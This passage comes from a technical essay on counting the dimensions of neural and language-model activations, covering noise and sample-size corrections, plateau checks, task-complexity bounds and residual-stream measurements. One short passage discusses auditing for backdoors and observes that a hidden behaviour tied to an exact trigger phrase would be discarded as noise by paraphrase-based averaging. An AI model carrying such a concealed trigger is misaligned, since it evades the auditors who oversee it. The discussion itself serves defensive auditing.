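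Noise also distorts other ways of counting dimensions. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) tested seven estimators, including the participation ratio and TwoNN, on artificial recordings. They made the recordings by drawing between 3 and 40 independent signals from the firing rates of a monkey's motor cortex and mixing them into 96 channels. Under heavy noise, most of the estimators gave too many dimensions. Noise that is independent in each channel pushes an estimate towards the number of channels, here 96. All the estimators failed when the true dimension was above 20 or when there was too little data.

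Fadanni and colleagues later used the same benchmark and judged one linear method, parallel analysis, more favorably. It shuffles each channel separately, which destroys the correlations between channels, and keeps only components larger than those in the shuffled data. On linearly mixed signals, its estimates were always close to the true number of dimensions, up to 40. Geometric estimators, which rely on distances between points, gave about 10 whenever the true number was 10 or more. So a language model's layer with a geometric estimate of 10 may have 10 dimensions or 40.

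TwoNN is also very sensitive to noise. When Chun and colleagues tested it on noisy, artificial curved data, it greatly overestimated the dimension. Their corrected participation ratio, applied within small balls around each point, recovered the true value. This method takes more computing time than TwoNN, and each ball must contain at least four points.

### More trials in monkey visual cortex

The participation ratio gives most weight to strong directions, so a moderate sample can estimate it fairly well. Counts that include weaker directions behave differently as data accumulate. Williamson and colleagues tracked one such count, shared dimensionality, in their macaque recordings. The animals faced a plain grey screen, with no stimulus to repeat, so the researchers treated each second of activity as one trial.

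The number of shared dimensions kept rising with more trials and more neurons, but the percentage of variance that neurons shared hardly changed. The strongest pattern, in which most of the neurons became more or less active together, accounted for over 60% of the shared variance, and the leading patterns kept nearly the same directions as the sample grew from 20 neurons to 80. The new dimensions were real enough to improve predictions of held-out data, but they carried little variance.

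A few hundred trials may not be enough to find everything important, as simulations in the same paper show. Williamson and colleagues built two networks, each with 4,000 excitatory neurons. In one, the neurons formed 50 tightly connected clusters, and the activity of 80 neurons over fewer than 1,200 trials was enough to characterise the shared dimensions. With larger samples, the count settled at around 20. In the other network, the connections were spread evenly, and with 80 neurons the analysis found no shared dimensions until it had 5,000 trials. With 500 neurons and 10,000 trials, it found 99.

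Those 99 dimensions together held only about 20% of the neurons' variance, with no strong pattern among them. The count was zero at 1,200 trials because there was too little data to detect them. A language model could also contain weak, widely spread structure that too small a sample would miss, and an auditor who found a few strong patterns early would have no sign of it.

### What counts as a repeat in a language model

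Running a language model again on the same input barely changes its activations, so the auditor has to decide which variation to count as noise. This is usually variation from the surrounding text, the wording, or the random sampling of the model's answer.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, treats the surrounding text as the source of noise. He trained eight copies of a small transformer with 768 activations per position in the residual stream. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. To find out how a layer represents a word piece, he put the word piece at the same position in many different texts and averaged the layer's vectors for it. He then calculated the participation ratio of these averages across word pieces.

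Oskin calls this measure "biased both ways". Averaging over a limited number of texts leaves some effect of the context in each vector, and this remainder adds roughly equal variance in all 768 directions. If the true ratio were 100 and the remainder added 10% to the total variance, the measured ratio would be 118. The small-sample bias lowers the ratio instead, because it makes the large eigenvalues too large and the small ones too small. The amount of context variation differed by a factor of 700 among the eight copies, so it could easily have distorted a comparison between them.

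To deal with the upward bias, Oskin split the texts into two halves with none in common and averaged each half separately. For each word piece *t* this gives two vectors, *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ, both with the mean over word pieces removed. He then computed

*M* = average over *t* of *a*ₜ*b*ₜᵀ

and took the participation ratio of (*M* + *M*ᵀ)/2. The context effects in one half are independent of those in the other, so their products average out, just as noise does across two recordings of a brain. The split changed the result by less than one dimension in every copy. The five copies that had trained well had ratios between 98 and 107 in the early layers, and the three that had trained badly had ratios between 30 and 46, so context noise does not explain the gap.

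Oskin writes that the split removes both biases, but it is hard to see how it could remove the downward one. Both halves contain the same word pieces, so if these are a sample from a larger vocabulary, each one is still paired with itself in the calculation of the squared eigenvalues, as in the example with 48 inputs. Many of his other measurements use 512 word pieces, for which Chun and colleagues' approximation would raise a ratio of 103 to about 129. The comparison between the copies would still hold, since the correction is larger for the well-trained ones, but the reported numbers would be too low. A careful estimate needs to both split the contexts and leave out self-pairs, because these steps correct different errors.

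Two paraphrases of each question can replace the two sets of contexts. This is sensible for studying how the model represents a question's meaning, but a poor choice for finding backdoors, because a hidden behaviour may depend on one exact phrase. Rewording the question then removes the trigger, and the calculation discards the model's response to that phrase as noise.

Random sampling matters when the auditor studies a model while it writes. The model usually draws each word piece at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so one prompt can lead to many answers, and the activations differ from the point where the answers first diverge. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used repeated sampling of this kind, although it measured answers, not activations. It compared 20 attempts at each question with 20 more in which the prompt also contained irrelevant text, and recorded how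 much the extra text changed the results on each question.

With so few attempts, some of the apparent change is luck. To find out how much, the researchers split the attempts at random into halves, calculated the changes in each half, and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. The correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.50 on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. These figures understate the reliability of the full set because each comes from comparing halves of the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), corrects 0.73 to 0.84 and 0.50 to 0.67. An auditor can do the same with any quantity measured for each input, such as the input's position along a principal component.

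### A procedure for one layer

An auditor should delete duplicate prompts before calculating anything, because the correction assumes independent inputs and would treat two copies of a prompt as separate ones. Tokens from the same document are not independent either, so a thousand token positions from ten documents provide much less information than a thousand independent inputs.

The auditor then plots the uncorrected ratio for random subsets of different sizes. The approximation predicts 46 for 60 prompts, 75 for 120, 109 for 240 and 141 for all 483. The curve is still rising at 483 prompts, so 141 is too low. The corrected estimate, which takes one factor of each product from each wording, should stay near 200 at every size. The method partly guarantees this flat curve, so the estimates' scatter around it at each size is more informative than its flatness.

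A stricter check is to split the prompts into two halves that share no source documents and calculate the corrected ratio for each. If one half gives 150 and the other 260, a few unusual prompts probably have a large effect on the result. Repeating the split many times shows whether the difference came from one unlucky split. Even if the halves agree, both come from the same collection of prompts, and no correction for sample size can make up for kinds of input missing from that collection.

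To estimate the spread, Reblitz-Richardson recommends random subsets over the more common bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size with replacement. A bootstrap sample of 240 texts contains only about 152 different ones, and the duplicates lower the ratio further. Using subsets of 240 texts, he estimated a ratio of 14.7 for the open-weight model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the marker just before its answer, with a 95% interval from 14.3 to 16.2. At the last position of the request, the ratio was 62.8.

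If the approximation holds for these texts, the correction would raise 14.7 to about 15.7 and 62.8 to about 85. The first change is within the reported interval, but the second is larger than most differences an auditor would want to discuss. A report should therefore give the uncorrected and corrected values, the interval, the number of distinct inputs, and what the auditor counted as a repeat.

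## Checking whether the count levels off

The corrections in the previous section work because the example layer has a true value, 200, to recover. In a real layer, the auditor might keep finding more directions as they collect more data, and their count would then depend on when they stopped. The usual check is to plot the count against the amount of data and look for a plateau. Chun and colleagues note that researchers tend to judge such plots by eye. Neuroscientists have made these plots with up to a million neurons, and they disagree about whether the count levels off.

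### A million neurons in mice, two thousand regions in fish

Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling*, imaged the cortex of mice that could run on a treadmill or groom themselves. They counted dimensions with shared variance component analysis, which includes a pattern only if it appears in two separate groups of neurons and in held-out data. The count kept rising with the number of neurons. Sixteen dimensions, all related to the animals' behaviour, accounted for half of the variance, and thousands more accounted for the rest. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, over 90% of the dimensions were unrelated to the mice's movements or to sensory input. Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, does not know what they are for but calls them "definitely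 a signal that is distinct from noise."

Wang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They imaged the whole brain of zebrafish larvae that were hunting or behaving spontaneously, and divided each brain into about 2,000 small regions, each probably containing several neurons. As they drew larger random subsets of these regions, the participation ratio rose at first and then levelled off. They take this to mean that the brain encodes experience with a finite set of dimensions.

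A difference in species probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues report similar results for recordings from mice. The teams also used different measures, and they may have sampled neurons in ways that affect the count.

### Why the participation ratio has a ceiling

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, write the participation ratio of *N* neurons as

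PR = *N* / (1 + *v*² + (*N* − 1)(*m*² + *s*²)).

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, *m* is the mean of the covariances between neurons, and *s* is the standard deviation of those covariances. All three are divided by the average variance. The covariance matrix has *N* entries on its diagonal and *N*(*N* − 1) off it, so the covariances dominate in a large population even if each one is tiny. As *N* grows, the ratio approaches 1/(*m*² + *s*²). Wang and colleagues derived the same limit, written as the squared mean variance divided by the mean squared covariance.

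Suppose *v* is 1, *m* is 0 and *s* is 0.1. The ratio is 4.8 for 10 neurons, 9.1 for 20, 33 for 100, 83 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. Someone who had measured it only for 10 and 20 neurons would think it grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

This explains why *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality grew linearly with the number of neurons recorded in the taste cortex of rats. The 27 groups of simultaneously recorded neurons averaged only about six members each, far too few to reveal a limit. Mazzucato and colleagues still predicted one. If every pair of neurons has the same correlation ρ, the limit is 1/ρ². If the neurons form *Q* clusters, with correlations only inside each cluster, the limit rises to *Q*/ρ². With 30 clusters and a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 750. If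 the experimenter happens to add neurons from each cluster in turn, dimensionality grows almost linearly at first, reaching exactly 30 for 30 neurons and about 58 for 60.

Dahmen and colleagues tested the formula on much larger samples. They first used 26 recordings from the visual cortex of mice, each with 125 to 520 neurons, to predict the ratio in larger populations. The predicted ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons. To check the extrapolation, they imaged up to about 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex, predicted the ratio from a random 275 of them, and compared it with the ratio they measured in the larger sample. On average, the two differed by less than one standard deviation of the prediction.

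They trace the ceiling to strong recurrent connections, through which the neurons in an area affect one another. These connections produce many weak correlations, some positive and some negative, so the mean covariance *m* stays small while the spread *s* is large. A model network with weaker recurrent connections had the same *v* and *m* but a smaller *s*, so its ceiling is higher. But in small samples, its ratio grew much like the strongly connected network's, so the early part of the curve is of little use for predicting the ceiling.

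The participation ratio can also grow without limit as *N* increases. Wang and colleagues point to models of balanced networks, where this happens because excitation and inhibition nearly cancel and the mean squared covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

### Why the count of reliable dimensions can keep rising

The participation ratio can stay bounded even when the number of directions doesn't. If the variance along the *n*th component is proportional to *n*^(−1.6) and there are infinitely many components, the participation ratio is still only about 4.5. The weak directions add almost nothing to the ratio, but each adds one to a count of reliable dimensions. The plateau in the zebrafish data therefore doesn't establish that the brain uses a finite set of dimensions.

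The best evidence that the choice of measure causes much of the disagreement comes from the mouse data. In their reply to reviewers, Wang and colleagues note that the team that recorded the million neurons also tried a count based on PCA, which leveled off. The count from shared variance component analysis of the same activity kept growing. Wang and colleagues leave applying that analysis to their own fish data for future research.

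Other recordings show similar growth. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, applies shared variance component analysis to data from three species. The analysis gives about 30 dimensions for the worm *C. elegans*, or 10% of its neurons, and hundreds for larval zebrafish, or less than 0.1% of their neurons. For the whole mouse brain, extrapolation gives from about 10,000 to about a million, depending on the data set. The counts grow roughly as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents from 0.5 in a zebrafish data set to 0.91 in a mouse one. A thousandfold increase in neurons therefore multiplies the count by about 32 at the lowest exponent and by about 540 at the highest. According to the roadmap, the variety of behaviour and stimuli and the length of the recording limit how many dimensions can appear.

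The count can grow steadily in this way even if a larger population contains no new patterns, because adding neurons can make the measurement more sensitive. In a deliberately simple model, all the neurons share a fixed list of patterns, each spread across the whole population, and every neuron adds its own independent noise. The variance along each shared pattern grows in proportion to the number of neurons, *N*, while the noise in any one direction stays the same, so weaker patterns become detectable. If the strength of the *n*th pattern is proportional to *n*^(−α) and the recording is long enough, the number of detectable patterns grows as *N*^(1/α). An α of 2 would give the exponent of 0.5, and an α of 1.1 would give 0.91.

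The participation ratio can also give misleading exponents. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, points out that the small-sample bias described in the previous section can look like growth. If the true ratio is 100, his version of the small-sample formula gives 33 for 50 samples and 66 for 200. On a log-log plot, that is growth with an exponent of 0.51, even though the true ratio is fixed. Between 1,000 and 4,000 samples, the exponent drops to 0.05. An exponent is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the range of sample sizes that produced it.

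### Whether the choice of neurons explains the rest

Wang and colleagues offer another possible reason for the apparently unlimited growth. They model neurons as points in a "functional space", where those with similar activity are close together. A random sample is scattered across this space from the start, but if researchers record one cluster and gradually widen it, the new neurons are less and less correlated with the old ones. The mean squared covariance therefore falls, and the ceiling rises, each time the sample grows. In their model, the participation ratio of a cluster containing a fraction *k* of the neurons is proportional to *k*^(2μ/*d*), where μ sets how quickly correlations weaken with distance and *d* is the dimension of the functional space. If μ/*d* is 0.25, a cluster with a quarter of the neurons has half the dimensions of the whole.

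But a microscope records neurons that are close together in the brain, and these need not be close in functional space. In the fish, the correlation between physical and functional position averaged only 0.335. With that value, and μ/*d* still at 0.25, the team's formula for sampling by brain region gives a count at most 3% below that of a random sample. Clustering could explain the mouse result only if physical position matched functional position much more closely in the mouse cortex than in the fish brain.

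The evidence from mice suggests that clustered sampling did not produce the growth. Amin used a recording of 11,311 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The participation ratio grew with an exponent of 0.346 when the sample was enlarged by adding neighbouring neurons, and 0.342 with random subsets of the same sizes. An unsigned online summary of the million-neuron study also reports similar growth at different recording densities and for samples distributed differently. However, the visual cortex is only part of the cortex, and an unsigned summary is weak evidence.

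So most of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, and little of it comes from the sampling. Nobody has yet explained what the thousands of weak dimensions do, or shown whether their number stops rising.

### A spectrum with no natural end

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask for the number of dimensions. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes several times. Their method, which is similar to cross-validated PCA, finds components using one set of images, then measures how much of the variance along each component repeats between viewings of other images. This variance fell as a power of the component's rank, from the first component to nearly the ten-thousandth. Gauthaman and colleagues call the dimensionality of such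 activity "ill-defined", because an estimate would mostly reflect the number of images or recording channels.

They could not detect most of the weak directions individually, so they averaged the variance over groups of neighbouring ranks, using wider groups further down the spectrum. Each group carried a signal. When they shuffled the image labels, the signal averaged out to zero, and the real signal was about ten times the upper limit of what the shuffled data produced by chance. An auditor could therefore know that a thousand weak directions contain something without being able to identify any of them, and so would have no specific direction to inspect.

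The straight line on the plot does not prove that the spectrum continues forever. A frontal brain region that is not mainly visual gave a spectrum about a tenth as strong but with a similar slope. Gauthaman and colleagues suggest that this kind of spectrum extends beyond the visual cortex, but the slopes could also be similar because the scanner or the analysis produces part of them. They also note that the exponent, about −1.6, depends on the statistical method.

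It is still a useful example of how a slowly falling spectrum affects a count. The table compares it with a quickly falling spectrum and with the invented 4,096-unit layer from earlier sections.

| Variance of the *n*th component | Participation ratio | Components for 80% | For 95% | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to e^(−*n*/10), no last component | 20 | 17 | 30 | 47 | 70 |
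| Proportional to *n*^(−1.6), no last component | 4.5 | 9 | 87 | about 1,270 | about 59,000 |
| Proportional to 1/*n*, 4,096 components | 48 | 692 | 2,626 | 3,748 | 4,060 |

When the spectrum falls exponentially, reducing the discarded variance tenfold always takes about 23 more components, so the choice between keeping 99% and 99.9% of the variance makes fairly little difference to an auditor. When the spectrum falls as *n*^(−α), with α greater than 1, the same reduction multiplies the number of components by 10^(1/(α − 1)), which is about 46 if α is 1.6. If α is 1 or less, the total variance keeps growing as components are added, so the number needed for a fixed share depends on the size of the layer.

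An auditor cannot detect this from the participation ratio. The ratio is lowest for the *n*^(−1.6) spectrum, even though that spectrum needs 27 times as many components as the exponential one to reach 99%.

### How few neurons can recover the shape

The shape of the activity may be easier to recover than the full list of its dimensions. Gao and colleagues asked how many neurons a researcher must record to see the same geometry as in the whole circuit. They measure the error as ε, the largest fractional change in the distance between any two points of the neural activity when the researcher keeps only the recorded neurons. The error will probably stay below ε if the number of recorded neurons *M* satisfies

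*M* ≥ (*K*/ε²)(*c*₁ log NTC + *c*₂ log *N* + *c*₃).

*K* is the number of task variables, such as the direction of a reach and the time since it began. NTC is neural task complexity, the upper limit on dimensionality introduced in the first section. *N* is the number of neurons in the circuit, and the three *c*'s are constants.

The logarithms help neuroscientists because log *N* grows by only half when the circuit has a billion neurons instead of a million. Improving precision is harder, because halving the error takes four times as many neurons.

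An example with three neurons shows why so few can be enough. Their activity traces a curve in a space with one axis per neuron, and recording only two of them gives the curve's shadow on a flat surface. If the curve runs at an angle to all three axes, the shadow has nearly the same shape whichever two are recorded. Gao and colleagues apply the mathematics of random projections, which describes how much a shadow distorts distances when the surface is randomly oriented. The same mathematics applies to recording a random set of neurons if the activity is randomly oriented relative to the neurons, meaning that each pattern is spread over many of them.

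The guarantee fails when activity is sparse. If only one neuron responds during part of a task, most random samples will leave it out, and that part of the curve will collapse in the sampled data. Gao and colleagues report that recordings from two monkeys confirmed their predictions. However, they could not record the whole motor cortex, so they treated the recorded neurons, 109 in one monkey and 42 in the other, as the complete circuit. The test therefore could not detect distortion from sparsely active neurons that the electrodes had missed.

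An auditor can avoid the problem that sparse units cause by measuring random mixtures of all the units. Gao and colleagues write that neuroscientists do not yet measure neural circuits this way, but an auditor who has every activation can do it with one matrix multiplication. The guarantee then holds however the activity is oriented, and the auditor can store a modest number of mixtures for each input and still compare the distances between inputs.

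An auditor who has all the units may also need fewer inputs. Landau's *A Statistical Theory of Inferring Population Geometry from Large-Scale Neural Recordings* reports that recording more neurons allows accurate estimates of the geometry from fewer trials. But neither result helps with kinds of input that the auditor never runs.

### The same shape from different mechanisms

Recovering the geometry also doesn't reveal how the circuit produces it. Suppose a recorded neuron's activity fades by 10% at every time step. The neuron might have a self-connection that feeds 90% of its activity back to it. Or it might have no self-connection and copy a hidden neuron that does. The recordings would be identical, and so would their dimension and shape. Cutting the recorded neuron's self-connection would end the slow fading in the first circuit, but the second has no such connection to cut. A researcher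 who fitted a model to the recorded neuron alone would probably choose the self-connection, because nothing in the data indicates a hidden neuron.

Networks with random wiring can reproduce much of what neuroscientists record. *Randomness with constraints* (2025) describes random networks with balanced excitation and inhibition that, without tuning, reproduced the selectivity of single cells and the patterns of correlation in mouse cortex. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, report that random networks also match the dimensionality of neural recordings, and they call for stronger experimental tests. Matching a dimension count is much easier than matching more detailed statistics, which can rule out some candidate networks. In the zebrafish, for example, the covariance spectrum of a random sample of regions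 had nearly the same shape as that of the whole brain, and the randomly connected network that Wang and colleagues tried did not reproduce this.

An auditor who records one layer of a language model also sees only part of the system. If a direction in the residual stream at layer 20 tracks some quantity, layer 20 may have computed that quantity, or layer 3 may have written it to the residual stream and the layers in between left it unchanged. The activations at layer 20 look the same in both cases. Unlike a neuroscientist, the auditor can record the earlier layers, read the weights and alter the activations to tell which happened.

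### Choosing where to stop

An auditor can't change the number of units in the model, so can only check whether the count levels off as the number of inputs grows. A plateau in the corrected participation ratio is weak evidence that it does, because the correction partly guarantees a plateau and the ratio mostly reflects the strong directions. The auditor should also plot the number of components needed for 95%, 99% and 99.9% of the variance, and the covariance spectrum on logarithmic axes. If the spectrum bends sharply downward, the bend suggests a natural cutoff, at least for those inputs. If the spectrum is still falling along a straight line where the data run out, there is no natural cutoff and the auditor has to choose one.

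The report should state that choice and what going further would require. For the *n*^(−1.6) spectrum, the auditor could write that they inspected 87 directions holding 95% of the variance, and that reaching 99% would take nearly 1,200 more. They would also need well over 1,270 inputs to estimate those further directions. A reader can then judge whether 95% was a reasonable place to stop. Writing only "The layer has 87 dimensions" would suggest that there were no more directions to inspect.

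The order in which the auditor adds inputs also affects the curve. Amin sorted prompts by topic and measured the participation ratio in four models from Pythia, a family of open language models. In every layer, the ratio grew faster when he added one whole topic at a time than when he added random prompts from all the topics, because the models used directions for each topic that they hardly used for the others. A curve that has levelled off on customer-service questions may rise again when the auditor adds questions about chemistry.

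## Testing whether the inputs were too narrow

To tell whether a low count comes from the model or from the prompts, an auditor needs to know the most dimensions the same prompts could have produced in a model with no constraints of its own. Gao and colleagues calculated such a limit, which they called neural task complexity, for monkeys reaching towards targets.

### How quickly activity can change direction

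A reach in these experiments lasts about 600 milliseconds, during which the point representing the neurons' activity traces a curve. The curve cannot turn instantly, because activity changes little within a few milliseconds. Gao and colleagues describe this smoothness with a correlation time, τ, the interval over which the correlation between two activity patterns falls to about 37%. The curve can bend only a little into a new dimension until roughly that much time has passed, so the number of dimensions it can span during a reach of duration *T* is proportional to *T*/τ.

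To find the constant, they use a table with a row and a column for every moment of the reach, where each entry measures how similar the activity is at two moments. Apart from a common scale factor, this table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the neurons' covariance matrix, so it gives the same participation ratio. That ratio is the square of the sum of the table's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries.

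The proof then replaces all the table's entries for moments 50 milliseconds apart with their average, and does the same for every other interval. The numerator stays the same, but the denominator shrinks or stays the same, because unequal numbers have a larger sum of squares than equal numbers with the same total. For example, 0.9² + 0.1² is 0.82, while 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5. The ratio therefore never falls. Setting the similarity between distant moments to zero has the same effect. After these steps, the table depends only on the curve's duration and smoothness. If similarity falls with the interval *t* as e^(−*t*²/τ²), which fitted the monkeys' data well, the ratio is √(2/π) × *T*/τ, or about 0.8 *T*/τ.

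The monkeys reached in eight directions, so activity also varied with the angle of the reach. Let Δ be the correlation length for angle, the counterpart of τ. A full circle is 2π radians, which leaves room for about 0.8 × 2π/Δ dimensions. The two numbers multiply, because activity could in principle unfold differently over time for each angle:

NTC = (2/π) × (*T*/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4*T*/(τΔ).

With more task variables, each one contributes another factor, its range divided by its correlation length. If *D* is the participation ratio of *M* recorded neurons, then

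*D* ≤ min(*M*, NTC).

The bound applies to the participation ratio and can be far too low for counts that include weak directions. For a single long trajectory with the smooth fall-off in similarity described above, capturing 99% of the variance takes about 1.45 times as many components as the bound. If similarity instead falls as e^(−*t*/τ), which has a sharp peak at zero, Gao and colleagues' formulas give about 20 times the bound.

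### Two monkeys reaching

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation time τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length for angle Δ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

For monkey H, the bound is 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or 10.5. Gao and colleagues infer that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the ratio above 10.5 in monkey H or 8.6 in the other monkey, if the additional neurons respond as smoothly as the recorded ones.

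Nobody could record that many neurons, so the team tested the prediction by leaving neurons out. Dropping a third or two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, hardly changed the dimensionality. Changing the task did change it, with dimensionality growing roughly in proportion to *T*/τ when the team analysed stretches of a reach lasting between 100 and 600 milliseconds.

They conclude that the activity is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness allow. That fairly describes monkey H, at 68% of the bound, but monkey G reaches only 53%, which leaves some room for other constraints.

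The formula can also help plan an experiment. If a monkey reached to any point on a sphere around its shoulder, the task would have a second angle. Assuming similar correlation lengths, Gao and colleagues estimate a bound of about 25 dimensions.

### When a low count is evidence about the circuit

If the dimension count is close to the number of neurons but far below the task complexity, the researcher has probably recorded too few neurons. If it is close to the task complexity but far below the number of neurons, as in both monkeys, this suggests that the task is too simple. In that case, only a richer task can reveal more dimensions. If the count is far below both limits, something in the circuit is limiting it.

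A count is evidence about the circuit only if it is far below both limits, because random activity could explain a higher count. Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons with random but smooth activity in a task with a complexity of 26, and the participation ratio was also 26. The same result from a real brain area would not show that the circuit did anything more than respond smoothly.

They also simulated a network of 400 neurons that does restrict its own activity. Its activity patterns form a chain in which each pattern excites the next. Signals build up along the chain, so the patterns near its end account for most of the variance. Over 800 time steps, with a correlation time of 7.8, the task complexity was 102, but the participation ratio was only 40.

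However, the bound does not fully separate the task from the circuit, because the experimenter sets the duration *T* but τ is measured from brain activity. If a circuit's wiring makes its activity change more slowly, τ is longer and the bound is lower, even though the task is the same. A count near the bound therefore shows that the range of the task and the smoothness of the activity are enough to explain the low dimensionality, but not why the activity is smooth.

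### Richer images, more dimensions

Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, tested whether richer inputs raise the number of dimensions in neural responses. They showed anaesthetised macaques three 30-second films: moving stripes (gratings), a natural scene of a monkey wading through water, and visual noise made of squares of random brightness. Capturing 90% of the variance in the films' pixels took 24 components for the gratings, 64 for the natural scene and 459 for the noise. In both animals, the neural responses, averaged over 120 showings, also had the fewest dimensions for the gratings and the most for the noise. Stronger responses cannot explain the higher dimensionality for the noise film, because the responses to it had the smallest total variance.

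The number of dimensions in the neural responses rose much less than the number in the pixels. Even for combinations of the films, the responses of 61 neurons in one animal needed at most 39 dimensions, and those of 81 neurons in the other needed at most 52. Responses to different films shared more directions than chance would predict. Responses to two gratings 30 degrees apart needed only 1.62 times as many dimensions as responses to one. A new kind of input may therefore add far fewer dimensions than it needs on its own.

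The number of inputs also doesn't reliably show how varied they are. Within a single second, the natural film produced no more dimensions than the gratings, because its successive frames looked alike. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the time points so that each one-second sample came from all over the film, the film produced more dimensions than the gratings. An auditor who samples token positions from one long document can similarly underestimate the number of dimensions.

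Cowley and colleagues then ran the films through an artificial network trained to recognise objects in over a million natural images. In the first layer, the films had the same order of dimensionality as in the monkeys' neurons. In deeper layers, dimensionality fell for the gratings and the noise but rose for the natural scene. So the inputs that look most varied may not have the most varied effects inside a network. Random strings of word pieces, for example, might produce many dimensions in a language model's early layers but few in the later ones.

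Stringer and colleagues found the 1/*n* spectrum in mice by recording the responses of about 10,000 neurons to 2,800 natural images (*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, 2019). Natural images have a similar spectrum, but the result persisted after the team removed that spectrum from the images. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar slope in macaques, though from only 166 neurons.

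Simpler sets of images gave steeper spectra in the mice, as Stringer and colleagues' theory predicts. If *d* variables describe the images and the responses vary smoothly with them, the variance of the *n*th component must eventually fall faster than *n*^(−(1 + 2/*d*)). The exponent can be close to 1 when *d* is large, but must be more than 1.5 for images that vary in four ways and more than 3 for gratings that differ only in orientation. A spectrum that fell exactly as *n*^(−3) would have 99% of its variance in the first six components.

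Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed the data from one mouse and found a participation ratio of about 140 for the 2,800 images and about 5 for 32 gratings. Some of that drop is small-sample bias, since a true ratio of 140 would be measured as about 26 with 32 inputs. The further drop from 26 to 5 probably reflects how similar the gratings are. Counting the components needed to reach 95% of the variance would have hidden this difference, because the count was about 27 for the gratings and about 28 for a set of 32 natural images, both close to the maximum of 31.

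### From reaches to prompts

Gao and colleagues also consider discrete inputs. For *P* separate stimuli, the task complexity is *P*, or *P* − 1 after centring. If an auditor records one activation vector for each of 50 prompts, those vectors can therefore span at most 50 dimensions, even if the model uses a thousand.

Filling in templates can produce many prompts without adding much variety. With 50 templates and 20 names, an auditor can write 1,000 prompts, which raises the bound to 999. But if the layer represents each prompt as one vector for the template plus one for the name, the templates contribute at most 49 directions and the names at most 19, for a total of 68. The remaining 931 directions can appear only if the layer responds to particular combinations of template and name.

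Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the measured ratio with the value for random activity. If *P* inputs produced unrelated patterns in *M* units, the ratio would be about

*P* / (1 + *P*/*M*).

For random activity in 4,096 units, the expected ratio is 47 with 48 prompts and 432 with 483 prompts. The earlier example layer, whose true ratio is 200, had values of 39 and 141. The layer is hard to tell apart from random activity with 48 prompts, but with 483 its patterns are clearly correlated.

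The correlation may still come from the prompts, since 483 rewordings of one question would also give a low ratio. In the reaching data, the correlation lengths accounted for similar inputs, but the number of prompts does not. A language model will therefore often appear to fall far below both limits even when the cause is the similarity of the prompts. The auditor has to change the prompts to find out whether they are the cause.

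### Eighteen language models and two sets of prompts

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured eighteen language models of 7 to 120 billion parameters using different sets of prompts. One set had 224 prompts (14 questions in 16 wordings each), all with one-token answers such as "yes" or a letter. Another had 96 story openings for the model to continue.

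For each prompt, Guda took the residual stream at the last token and removed its component along the direction the model uses to score the token it is about to predict. Guda then used PCA to find the directions along which the remainder varied most between prompts. The reported figure is the participation ratio within those directions, averaged over five depths in the model. Guda counts these directions as part of a "prediction interface" close to the output, but they come from all five depths, not just the last layers.

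In the ten models trained to follow instructions, the ratio averaged 3.97 for the questions and 13.6 for the story openings. It did not grow with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but comparisons within model families support the result. On the story openings, the ratio was 9.3 for one Llama model and only 10.7 for another twice as wide, and it fell from 14.3 in a narrower Qwen model to 12.8 in a wider one. As with the monkeys' neurons, changing the inputs made much more difference than adding units.

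Sample size cannot explain the rise from 4 to 14, because the story set was smaller, which would lower its ratio. However, the two sets differ in both variety and type of answer, since one requires a fixed answer and the other allows free continuation. Either difference could have raised the count. A cleaner comparison would keep the type of answer the same and change only the number of topics.

The figure of 4 may also partly reflect how Guda built the questions. The 16 wordings combine four two-way choices: which paraphrase to use, how to restrict the answer, whether to add irrelevant text at the start, and how to specify the output format. If the model added one vector for each choice, the wordings would produce at most four directions. Guda also describes the leading directions as tracking surface form. The match could be a coincidence, since individual models ranged from 2.3 to 5.0.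 Adding a fifth choice would be an easy way to check.

Both figures describe only the leading directions, not the whole residual stream. Guda kept as many leading directions as the participation ratio, then recalculated the ratio within them, which lowers it. In the invented layer, for example, the ratio would drop from 48 to 12. After Guda removed the leading directions in two rounds, the ratio for the remaining directions ranged across models from 28 to 64 for the questions and from 33 to 51 for the story openings. The clear rise was therefore in the leading directions, although the small number of story openings may have hidden a rise in the rest.

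### Widening the prompts step by step

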